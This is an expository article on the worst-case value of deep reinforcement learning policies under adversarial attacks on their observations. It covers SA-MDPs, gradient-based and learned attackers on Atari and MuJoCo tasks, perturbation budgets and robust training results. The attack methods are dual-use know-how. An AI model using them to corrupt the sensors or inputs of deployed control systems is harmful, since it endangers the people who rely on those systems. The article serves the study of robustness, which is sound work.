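# The worst-case value of a deep reinforcement learning policy under attacks on its observations

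## Policies, returns and attacks on what an agent observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on an observation of the current situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Such networks have learned to play video games from screen images, make simulated robots run and drive cars.

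Researchers usually evaluate a trained policy by running it many times and averaging the reward it collects. This average, called the policy's natural reward, is based on correct observations. But sensors drift and people can tamper with them, and a policy with a high natural reward may lose most of it when its observations are off by an amount no human would notice. Researchers therefore also consider the worst-case value, which is the policy's average reward when an attacker alters its observations in the most harmful way within a fixed limit.

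### States, actions and returns

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \rho_0, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of the environment's possible states, and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that step, and $\rho_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives each action a probability in each state, and a deterministic policy gives one action probability 1.

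The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The discounted return of a run is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In a small example task, the agent first chooses between stopping and going on. Stopping gives a reward of 3 and ends the run. Going on gives a reward of 1, the next step gives 0, and the third step gives 5 for the right move and 0 for the wrong one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that goes on and makes the right move at the third step has a return of $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 5.05$.

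The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. For a policy that always chooses the best last move, $Q^\pi$ in the first state is 5.05 for continuing and 3 for stopping, even though stopping gives a larger immediate reward. If that policy continues with probability 0.8, the value of the first state is $0.8 \times 5.05 + 0.2 \times 3 = 4.64$.

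Both functions obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give for $V$ as

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the small task, going on leads to a state with value $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the value of going on is $1 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 5.05$, as before.

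### What the scores measure

Most experiments on attacked policies use one of two training methods. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes the last few frames of a video game and estimates $Q$ for every available action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. PPO removes the incentive for any single update to move these probabilities far from their old values, because large updates tend to ruin a working policy. It also suits tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torque on a joint.

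Those continuous tasks mostly run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard versions of these tasks, lists eleven in its *MuJoCo* documentation. Four are common in the literature on attacks: Hopper, a single leg that must hop; Walker2d, which has two legs; HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs; and Ant, which has four legs and moves in three dimensions. The policy receives a short list of numbers instead of an image. Hopper's list has eleven numbers, including the height of the torso, the angles of the joints and their speeds.

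Under the rules in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, a hopper scores 1 point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, which usually means a fall. A hopper that stood still for a full run would score about 1,000. The foundation's threshold for a good score is 3,800, which requires a speed of roughly 2.8 metres per second over a full run. A hopper that moves at that speed but falls after 100 steps scores only 380, so a low score under attack usually means an early fall.

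In HalfCheetah, by contrast, falling does not end a run, staying upright earns no bonus, and moving backward earns negative reward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation. An agent under attack can therefore finish with a negative score. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* documentation lists the threshold as 4,800 for HalfCheetah and 6,000 for Ant, so a raw score of 3,000 is respectable in one task and poor in another. Scores also differ between versions of the same task, so comparisons are safest within one version.

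Atari games are the other common test. The observation is the screen, and the reward is the change in the game's score. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle, winning a point when the ball passes the opponent and losing one when it passes the agent. A game's total reward ranges from −21, if the agent loses every point, to +21, if it wins every point. Published scores are normally undiscounted sums of reward averaged over several runs, whatever discount the training used.

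### A wrong reading in an unchanged world

Picture a car that finds its position by GPS and plans its route from there. The reading is a little off. The car's policy responds sensibly to the position it receives, and the car drives into a wall, because the real car is somewhere else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* to introduce the attack that concerns us here. An observation attacker replaces the true state $s_t$ with a false one, $\nu(s_t)$, and each step then runs as

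$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The false state directly affects only the policy's choice of action. The next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state. The attack happens at test time, when the network's weights are frozen and the victim cannot adapt.

The worst case matters even when nobody is malicious because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the attacker can also stand for the worst measurement error that a sensor might produce. In the usual model of imperfect sensing, the partially observable MDP, errors follow fixed probabilities, so the model does not capture an attacker that picks the most damaging error for each state.

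Several related problems have similar names. In a robust MDP, the policy receives the true state, and the adversary changes the dynamics, such as the mass of a limb or the friction of the floor. In an attack on actions, the policy chooses correctly, but something alters the command before it reaches the motors. Poisoning corrupts the data or rewards during training, which damages the policy itself. A hostile opponent in a shared game can only make legal moves, which change the true state. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes opponents in simulated robot contests that are not strong players but win by moving in ways that give the victim real but confusing observations.

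The question would be trivial if the attacker could show anything, so there has to be a limit. Attacks are usually limited to an $l_p$ ball, the set of all observations $x$ with $\lVert x - s \rVert_p \le \epsilon$, where $s$ is the true observation and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The subscript $p$ determines how distance is measured. Under $l_\infty$ it is the largest change to any single number, and under $l_2$ it is the straight-line distance.

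Suppose the observation is two numbers, a torso height of 1.25 and a tilt of 0.00, and the budget is 0.1. The $l_\infty$ ball is a square around the true observation, so the attacker can move both numbers by the full 0.1 and show (1.35, 0.10). The $l_2$ ball is the circle inside that square. It excludes this point, whose distance from the true observation is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$. An attacker who shifts both numbers equally under $l_2$ can move each by only about 0.07.

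For an observation of $n$ numbers, the corners of the $l_\infty$ ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the edge of the $l_2$ ball with the same $\epsilon$. The difference is modest for two numbers, but a typical Atari input has $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$, which makes the ratio 168. A budget is therefore very little use unless its norm is also given.

### The first attacks, 2017 and 2018

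The methods came from image recognition. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing tools for reinforcement learning, traces the line back to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, and to Goodfellow and colleagues, who supplied a fast way of computing such changes, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. The method takes the gradient of the network's loss $J$ with respect to the input $x$ and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

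$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. Tiny changes to the pixels are enough because their effects add up. If the output were a weighted sum of 28,224 pixels with weights of equal size, moving each pixel by 0.001 in the right direction would shift the output by about 28 times the size of one weight. If each pixel moved by the same amount in a random direction, the effects would mostly cancel, and the output would typically shift by about 0.17 times the size of one weight.

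In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (February 2017) applied FGSM to trained game-playing policies. A policy has no correct labels, so they treated the policy's preferred action as the correct one and computed the change that pushed the network away from it. They perturbed every frame in four Atari games, attacking policies trained with DQN and two other methods. An $l_\infty$ budget of 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also often worked, so the attacker did not need the victim's weights. However, one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004 on this scale, so rounding would erase a change of 0.001. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the image had left the screen and before it entered the network.

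Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared crafted perturbations with random noise. In Pong, random noise of up to 0.02 did little harm, while FGSM perturbations succeeded at far smaller sizes. Kos and Song also varied the timing of the attack. Altering every tenth frame was not very effective. Altering about the same number of frames per game (120 against 125) did much more damage when they chose only frames where the victim's value estimate was high, which occur just before a point.

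*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes the every-frame attack as a direct extension of attacks on classifiers, because it computes each perturbation independently. But a policy's mistake, unlike a classifier's, affects what happens next. Lin and colleagues therefore formulated the problem of choosing which steps to attack, and how, to minimize the expected total reward. They judged this problem too hard to solve and instead used a heuristic that attacks only when the policy strongly favors one action, and then pushes it toward the action it ranks lowest. Over five Atari games, this reduced reward as much as the every-frame attack did, with a quarter as many interventions.

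All this work used images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) turned to tasks with short numerical observations, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, and used an $l_2$ budget. They also objected to the borrowed loss, because making the best action less likely may only promote the second best, which can be nearly as good. Their attack steers the victim toward the action with the lowest $Q$. Later attacks of this kind took several small gradient steps instead of one large step, and *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark paper, reports that these iterative versions often do more harm.

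Defences from the same period were weak. Zhang and colleagues cite an early attempt by Behzadan and Munir in which training on attacked frames raised a Pong agent's score under attack from −21 to only −5.

Aiming at the lowest $Q$ is an improvement because $Q$ includes future reward, but $Q$ is computed as if every later observation will be correct. In the earlier small task, going on has a $Q$ of 5.05 and stopping has a $Q$ of 3, so this attacker makes the victim stop, which gives the victim a return of 3. If the attacker can also spoil the last move, it does better by leaving the first observation alone and showing a false reading only at the third step. The victim then gets 1 point for going on and 0 instead of 5 at the third step, for a return of 1. To find such a plan, an attacker has to look ahead over the whole run, as later learned attackers do.

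## How the worst-case value of a fixed policy is defined

To plan over a whole run, an attacker needs to know exactly what it may change and what it should minimize. Zhang and colleagues set this out in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one extra entry:

$$(S, A, B, R, P, \gamma).$$

The extra entry $B$ assigns each state $s$ a perturbation set $B(s)$ of all observations the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. In experiments $B(s)$ is usually an $l_p$ ball around $s$, but the theory holds for any set.

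The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$ in each state $s$. The victim acts on that observation, and the next state depends on the true state and the victim's action. Zhang and colleagues assume that $\nu$ is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change over time. These restrictions do not weaken the attacker against a fixed victim without memory. Such a victim is part of the attacker's environment, so choosing observations is an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy of this kind.

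With the victim $\pi$ and the attacker $\nu$ both fixed, the pair behaves like a single policy, written $\pi \circ \nu$, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. It therefore has an ordinary value function $V^{\pi \circ \nu}$. The worst-case value of the victim is the lowest such value that any allowed attacker can produce:

$$\underline{V}^{\pi}(s) = \min_{\nu} V^{\pi \circ \nu}(s).$$

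The same attacker reaches this minimum in every state. Averaging $\underline{V}^{\pi}$ over the starting states gives a single number for the whole policy.

### A Bellman equation with a minimum in it

Comparing all possible attackers one by one would be hopeless. With 100 states and 10 allowed observations in each, there are $10^{100}$ of them. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case value instead obeys a recursion much like the ordinary Bellman equation:

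$$\underline{V}^{\pi}(s) = \min_{x \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \underline{V}^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The false observation $x$ appears only inside $\pi$, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$. The recursion can take the minimum at each state because the attacker's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in the next. The attacker can therefore pick the most damaging observation now, assuming it will do the same later.

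In the earlier task of stopping or going on, the recursion finds the attack that accounts for later steps. If the attack spoils the last move, the second and third steps are worth 0. At the first step, going on is then worth 1 and stopping is worth 3, so the minimum is 1.

That task ends after three steps, so we can work backward from the end. In a task without a fixed end, the usual method is to start with any guess for the values, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. We write $\mathcal{L}V$ for the result of updating a guess $V$ once. The method works because $\mathcal{L}$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together.

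To see why, take two guesses $V$ and $W$ that differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any one observation $x$, the rewards in the two updates are identical and cancel. What remains is an average of the differences at the next state, multiplied by $\gamma$, which is at most $\gamma d$. So for each $x$ in $B(s)$ the two updates give numbers at most $\gamma d$ apart. Taking minimums cannot widen the gap: the observation that minimizes the update of $W$ gives at most $\gamma d$ more in the update of $V$, and the minimum for $V$ is no higher than that. The same argument works with $V$ and $W$ exchanged. Hence

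$$\max_s \left|(\mathcal{L}V)(s) - (\mathcal{L}W)(s)\right| \le \gamma \max_s \left|V(s) - W(s)\right|.$$

The Banach fixed-point theorem implies that exactly one set of values stays unchanged under the update, and that repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. These are the worst-case values. An attacker that always shows the minimizing observation achieves them, and no attacker can make the victim's value lower.

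The discount factor determines how quickly the iteration converges. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a starting guess of 0 is wrong by at most 100, and each sweep over the states removes at least 1% of the remaining error. After 917 sweeps the error is below 0.01. This is quick when the states fit in a table, but each sweep must visit every state and try every observation in its perturbation set. Dividing each of the eleven numbers in Hopper's observation into ten levels would give a hundred billion states. For neural network policies, the equation therefore serves as a definition, and researchers approximate its solution with learned attackers or compute bounds on it.

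### Three states worked through

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task small enough to solve by hand. The task has three states in a ring and two actions, staying put or moving to the next state. The agent earns 1 point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time.

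Without an attacker, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns a point at every step, so its value is $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$ from every starting state. An attacker can reduce this value to 0 by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent then stays in state 1 and moves in the other two, which earns nothing. The recursion gives the same result. In state 1, for example, if every future value is 0, showing the true state gives a reward of 1 and showing state 2 gives 0, so the minimum is 0.

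An agent that instead flips a fair coin to decide whether to move earns half a point per step on average and has a value of 50 in every state. The attacker cannot lower this value, because the agent's behavior does not depend on its observations. The previous policy has twice this value without an attacker, but its value falls to zero with one.

Any policy that ignores its observations is immune in the same way, whether or not its probability of moving is one half. Solving the three equations for other probabilities of moving gives the following worst-case values.

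| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move with probability 0.05 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

A policy that moves a tenth of the time does better than the coin flip from every state. In the long run both policies spend a third of their time in each state, but the one that rarely moves averages 0.9 points per step in states 2 and 3 and 0.1 in state 1. Its overall average is about 0.63 points per step, compared with 0.5 for the coin flip. The example is extreme, since an attacker that can pass off any state as any other makes observations useless. Realistic attackers are far more limited, and a policy that ignored its observations would do badly at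 a task like driving. But the example shows that a policy's natural value guarantees nothing about its worst-case value except an upper bound.

### Why attack reward can exceed natural reward

The ceiling takes one line to prove. As long as $B(s)$ contains $s$ itself, the attacker may leave every observation alone, and a minimum over all attackers cannot exceed the result of that one:

$$\underline{V}^{\pi}(s) = \min_{\nu} V^{\pi \circ \nu}(s) \le V^{\pi}(s).$$

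By the same reasoning, the true average reward under any particular attacker is at least the worst-case value. Natural reward and attack reward are therefore both upper bounds on the worst-case value, but either one can be higher than the other.

A policy's reward under an attack can be far above its worst-case value. Zhang and colleagues trained a Walker2d policy with PPO and attacked it in five ways, with an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.05. Its reward was 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise, and above 4,460 under two other attacks. It fell to 914 under Robust Sarsa, an attack that first learns an action-value function for the victim and then steers it toward actions with low value. Anyone who had tried only the three milder attacks would have thought the policy nearly immune. The worst-case value may be lower than 914, since that is only the lowest reward that these five attacks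 found.

Sometimes an attack reward is higher than the natural reward. In the same experiments, a PPO policy for Humanoid, a task with a simulated human body, scored 5,271 without interference and 5,648 under random noise. The policy was not robust, since combining Robust Sarsa with another attack cut its score to 884. An attack reward can exceed the natural reward in two ways.

One is that the false observations help the victim. A victim under attack is still a policy in the original environment, so if the victim were optimal, no attacker could improve it. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and a weak attacker may accidentally push one toward a better action. In an extreme case, a policy in the three-state task takes the wrong action in every state, staying in state 1 and moving in the other two, and earns 0. An attacker that shows it state 2 in state 1, and state 1 elsewhere, turns it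 into the best possible policy, with a value of 100.

Attackers can also minimize the wrong quantity. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so Zhang and colleagues adapted an older attack to show the victim whichever nearby observation has the lowest estimated value. But an observation with a low estimated value need not cause a bad action in the true state. This attack left the Humanoid policy with a reward of 5,495, again above its natural reward.

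The other explanation is sampling noise. Each of these averages comes from 50 runs. The unattacked Humanoid scores had a standard deviation of 1,074, which gives their average a standard error of about 150. The gap of 377 is about two and a half times that, so noise is a possible but somewhat unlikely explanation. Three or four very early falls among the 50 unattacked runs could produce the gap.

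A smaller mismatch is that the worst-case value uses discounted reward, while published scores are usually undiscounted sums. An attacker that minimizes the discounted value gives extra weight to early losses, so it may not produce the lowest possible score.

### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Everything so far concerns an already trained policy. Its worst-case value always exists and is unique, and for a small task, repeated updates are enough to find it. Finding the policy with the highest worst-case value is much harder.

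*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares the computing time needed to find an optimal attack on a fixed policy with the time needed to find an optimal defense. The attacker can tamper with states, observations, actions and rewards. When the environment is finite and the victim is fixed, an optimal attack takes polynomial time to compute, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper treats defense as a game in which the victim commits to a policy first and the attacker responds. If the attacker can alter observations, finding the best defense is NP-hard, even approximately, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely to exist. If the attacker cannot alter observations, the best memoryless defense can be computed efficiently in a broad class of cases. Tampering with observations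 is harder to defend against because the victim must choose its action without knowing which state it is in.

It is not obvious what "best" should mean for a policy, though this causes no trouble in an ordinary MDP. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is the best one for every distribution of starting states. Ordinary MDPs always have such a policy, and it can be stationary (dependent only on the current state) and deterministic. Zhang and colleagues use their three-state task to prove that both properties can fail in an SA-MDP.

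Randomizing can help. The task has eight deterministic policies. Six of them stay after some observations and move after others, so the attacker can always cause the wrong action, and their worst-case value is 0 in every state. Of the other two, always staying earns nothing from state 1, and always moving earns about 33 from any state. Neither matches the coin flip's 50 in every state. This could not happen in an ordinary MDP, because the value of a random choice is an average over actions, and the best action is at least as good as the average. Under attack, the agent cannot reliably match its action to the true state. The attacker can cause a deterministic policy to make a mistake every time, but a random policy makes that mistake only some of the time.

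Even among random policies, none is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from state 2, since always staying does. The attacker can show any observation in state 2, so the policy would have to stay with certainty after every observation. But it would also have to earn something from state 1, since the coin flip does. That requires some chance of moving after every observation, because the attacker could forever show any observation that made the agent stay for certain.

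A compromise can greatly lower the worst-case value. Suppose an agent always stays, except that it moves 1% of the time when it sees state 1. Its value starting in state 1 is still 0, because the attacker shows it state 2. Its value starting in state 2, where the attacker now shows it state 1, drops from 100 to 74.5, and its value starting in state 3 drops to 49.7.

### When the conflict disappears

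Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that such conflicts are rare in practice. They restrict the attacker to observations that have the same optimal action as the true state. Under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy, which is stationary and deterministic, also has the highest worst-case value from every state. It takes the same action whichever allowed observation it receives, so its worst-case value equals its natural value. No policy has a higher natural value, and a policy's worst-case value never exceeds its natural value, so no policy can have a higher worst-case value.

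How useful this is depends on how often the condition holds. In the three-state task it fails in every state. Li and colleagues argue that the states where it fails are a negligible share of those in complex tasks, and they report that under standard gradient attacks the true and false observations usually called for the same action. This is plausible for small budgets and a handful of actions, where the condition fails only in states near the boundary between one best action and another. It is less convincing as a general rule, because an attacker that plans ahead has an incentive to steer the victim toward those boundary states, however rare they are otherwise. Their theory also assumes a finite set of actions. When the action is a set of joint torques, the best action normally shifts a little with any change of state, so exact agreement would be rare.

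Their result also concerns the exact optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates. A network can score well on average and still choose bad actions for particular observations that the attacker can produce.

### Policies with memory

The other option is to give the agent a memory. A sequence of observations may reveal something that no single observation does, but a policy that depends only on the current observation can't use that information. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy that uses the full history could be best from every state.

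Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the same three-state task to prove that there may be no history-dependent policy that is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn something from state 1, even against an attacker that always shows the truth. So after seeing state 1 and staying some number of times in a row, it must have a chance of moving. Suppose instead that the agent starts in state 3 and the attacker shows state 1 at every step. The agent sees the same history, so it has the same chance of moving, which would lose a point and take it out of a state where staying would have earned 1 per step forever. The policy's value from state 3 is therefore below 100, and always staying does better there.

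The difficulty comes entirely from requiring one policy to suit every starting state. If the agent knows that it starts in state 1, it can move once and then stay forever, ignoring all observations, and earn the full 100 whatever the attacker does. The same plan earns 99 from state 2. It earns nothing from state 3, because the first move takes the agent to state 1 and it stays there.

Kaplowitz and colleagues show that once the starting state, or the probability of each starting state, is given, a best policy with memory always exists. It is also one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the agent nor the attacker can do better by changing its own. They then give a method for finding an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$ by changing. (This $\epsilon$ is a tolerance on value and has nothing to do with the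 attacker's budget.)

The method converts the SA-MDP into a game in which one player sees the true state and the other does not, a type of game for which Horák and colleagues already have a solver. The solver requires both players to move at the same time, so the conversion splits each step into two. The attacker picks an observation in the first half and the agent acts in the second, while the other player has only a dummy move. Discounting by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ per half-step, and scaling up the rewards to match, leaves the total return unchanged. The solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, and stops when the bounds at the start of the game are within $\epsilon$ of each other.

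Memory can help either side. In one small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve by hand, it helps the attacker. The agent first plays A, which leads to state Y or Z with equal probability, or B, which leads to X or Y. It then sees a report of the state and makes a final move. It can bet on Y, for a reward of 2 if correct and −2 if not, or move cautiously, for a reward of at most 0 in X and Z and −1 in Y. The attacker may report X as Y, Y as Z, and Z as X, or tell the truth. An attacker that remembers the agent's first move can always report Z after A and Y after B. The reports then carry no information, and the agent can expect no more than 0. An attacker without memory cannot do this, because it would have to report Y as Z after A but truthfully after B. The best it can do is mix the two reports evenly, which leaves the agent with 0.25.

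Kaplowitz and colleagues found that memory helped the agent in a test on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. At first the attacker had no effect, because the agent could follow a fixed sequence of moves from the standard start without looking at the screen. They therefore began each game in one of two states, chosen at random, with screens similar enough for the attacker to make one look like the other. Over 12 decisions, the agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker, about 0.759 under attack when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did, so by remembering what it had seen, the agent recovered more than half of the value it would otherwise have lost.

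The number of possible histories limits the length of game this approach can solve. In tests on randomly generated games, every two additional steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30. A ten-step game with 3.1 million states took about 37 minutes and 8.6 gigabytes of memory to solve, while a full run in Hopper has 1,000 steps.

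## What the perturbation set decides

In the three-state task, the attacker could pass off any state as any other, and the value of the best policy fell from 100 to 0. If the attacker could only pass off states 2 and 3 as each other, the policy would keep its full value of 100, because it stays put in both. Only the perturbation set $B(s)$ differs between the two cases, so a worst-case value can't be interpreted without knowing which set it refers to.

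The usual perturbation set is still the one from 2020, an $l_\infty$ ball with the same radius at every step. Andam and colleagues used it in September 2026.

### What a budget means for a joint or a pixel

All the numbers in an observation share an $l_2$ budget. A budget that lets the attacker shift every pixel of an Atari input by one brightness level also lets it change a single pixel by 168 levels out of 255, or a hundred pixels by about 17 levels each. The $l_\infty$ ball suits sensors that each have their own error limit. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and guarantees based on adding random noise to the observations use $l_2$, so their budgets are not comparable with those below.

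Zhang and colleagues used $l_\infty$ budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 1/255 for Atari, which became customary. Later work usually uses 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, and often also tests 3/255 on Atari. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 for Ant, so their Ant results are not directly comparable with later ones.

For the robots, these budgets apply to normalized observations. Normalization usually means subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training runs. A budget of 0.075 is therefore 7.5% of a standard deviation. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, the attacker can misreport it by up to 0.015 radians, or just under one degree. Without normalization, a budget of 0.075 would allow an error of more than four degrees in an angle and 7.5 centimetres in the height of the torso.

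Normalization uses standard deviations from the policy's own training, so two hoppers tested at 0.075 may not face the same physical attack. If one swings its joints twice as widely as the other, it faces errors twice as large in degrees.

For image observations, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker make each pixel up to one intensity level brighter or darker. A budget of 3/255 allows up to three levels, which is still very hard to see.

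### Limits per step and limits per run

In an SA-MDP the attacker gets the full budget again at every step, up to 1,000 times in a Hopper run. A different kind of limit covers the whole run, for example by allowing at most $k$ false observations. The attacker's choice now affects what it can do later, so the recursion must also keep track of how many attacks are left:

$$\underline{V}_k(s) = \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \underline{V}_k(s')\big],\ \min_{x \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \underline{V}_{k-1}(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

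The first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of attacking now. With no attacks left, $\underline{V}_0$ is the ordinary value $V^\pi$.

In the three-state task with its original perturbation set, each attack takes one point from the best policy and has no lasting effect. Early points count most, so the attacker should attack immediately, and the policy's value under $k$ attacks is $100 \times 0.99^k$. Ten attacks reduce it to 90.4 and a hundred to 36.6. In Hopper, a few well-timed attacks might do nearly all the damage, because a fall ends the run.

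Experiments show the same dependence on the task. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked DQN policies with generated images, either at every step or at no more than a quarter of the steps. In Pong, the two attacks were almost equally damaging, with scores of −21.0 and −20.8 respectively. In Freeway, the score fell from 34.1 without an attack to 1.2 with the full attack and 19.6 with the limited one. In the shooting game Doom, it fell from 75.4 to −354 and 55 respectively.

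### Why one budget is not enough

At $\epsilon = 0$, the worst-case value equals the natural value. As $\epsilon$ grows, the worst-case value can only fall or stay level, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. The size of the drop can differ greatly between policies.

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested policies from four training methods at four budgets. The methods were plain PPO; SA-PPO, which adds a penalty on how much the policy's actions change within $B(s)$; ATLA-PPO, which alternates between training the policy and training an attacker; and WocaR-PPO, which trains a network to estimate the worst-case value and favors actions with high estimates. The table gives the loss of discounted return on Hopper under the most damaging of four attacks.

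| Training method | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.0 | 162.3 | 168.9 | 198.5 |
| SA-PPO | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 |
| ATLA-PPO | 17.3 | 78.7 | 103.0 | 136.8 |
| WocaR-PPO | 1.2 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 151.7 |

At a perturbation size of 0.15, WocaR-PPO lost a quarter as much as ATLA-PPO, but at 0.20 it lost more. Testing only at 0.05 would have shown WocaR-PPO and SA-PPO to be almost equally robust, and missed that one of them fails badly before 0.20 while the other loses little. We seldom know the exact size of a sensor's errors, so it matters how close a policy is to such a drop.

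A curve of return against attack budget also helps check the attacks. On HalfCheetah, the WocaR-PPO policies had a return of 324.8 against a learned attacker at a budget of 0.05 and 328.4 at 0.10. The true worst-case value cannot rise with the budget, so the increase must come from sampling noise or from an attacker that did not find the strongest attack. The difference here is small enough to be noise. A large rise would mean that the return measured at the larger budget was well above the worst-case value.

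### Sensors that matter unequally

Chen and colleagues mainly object that using one radius for every sensor and every state makes little physical sense. They added the same constant to each number in Hopper's observation, one at a time. The policy scored 3,548 with correct observations. Adding 0.4 to the torso's tilt gave a score of 3,584, but adding 0.4 to the torso's rotation speed reduced the score to 415.

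They therefore replace the ball with a box whose half-width $r_i(s)$ can vary by sensor $i$ and state $s$. They also fix a tolerable loss of discounted return, $\beta$, and look for the largest set that keeps the worst-case loss within it, whereas the usual approach fixes the set and measures the loss.

An exact answer is out of reach, because it would require knowing which states the policy visits under every possible attack. Chen and colleagues use the states it visits without an attack, and add a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, on attacks that greatly change the policy's actions. After approximating the effect of small perturbations by a quadratic function, they get a formula for each half-width:

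$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

Here $g_i$ measures how directly a small error in sensor $i$ changes the expected quality of the action, $M_i$ bounds the curvature of that effect, and $\kappa$ is a single number that grows with $\beta$. The formula sets narrow limits for sensors the policy is sensitive to. It takes little enough computation to use at every step of a run.

The largest loss from the four attacks was within the tolerance $\beta$ in 77% of 48 tests, and within 1.25 times $\beta$ in 85%. Some losses were more than three times the tolerance. With $\beta$ set to 40, ATLA-PPO lost 127.7 on Hopper and SA-PPO lost 128.3 on Walker2d. The method also depends on setting $\alpha$ by hand for each task and training method. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, PPO's loss on HalfCheetah at a tolerance of 20 rose from 17.2 to 285.3.

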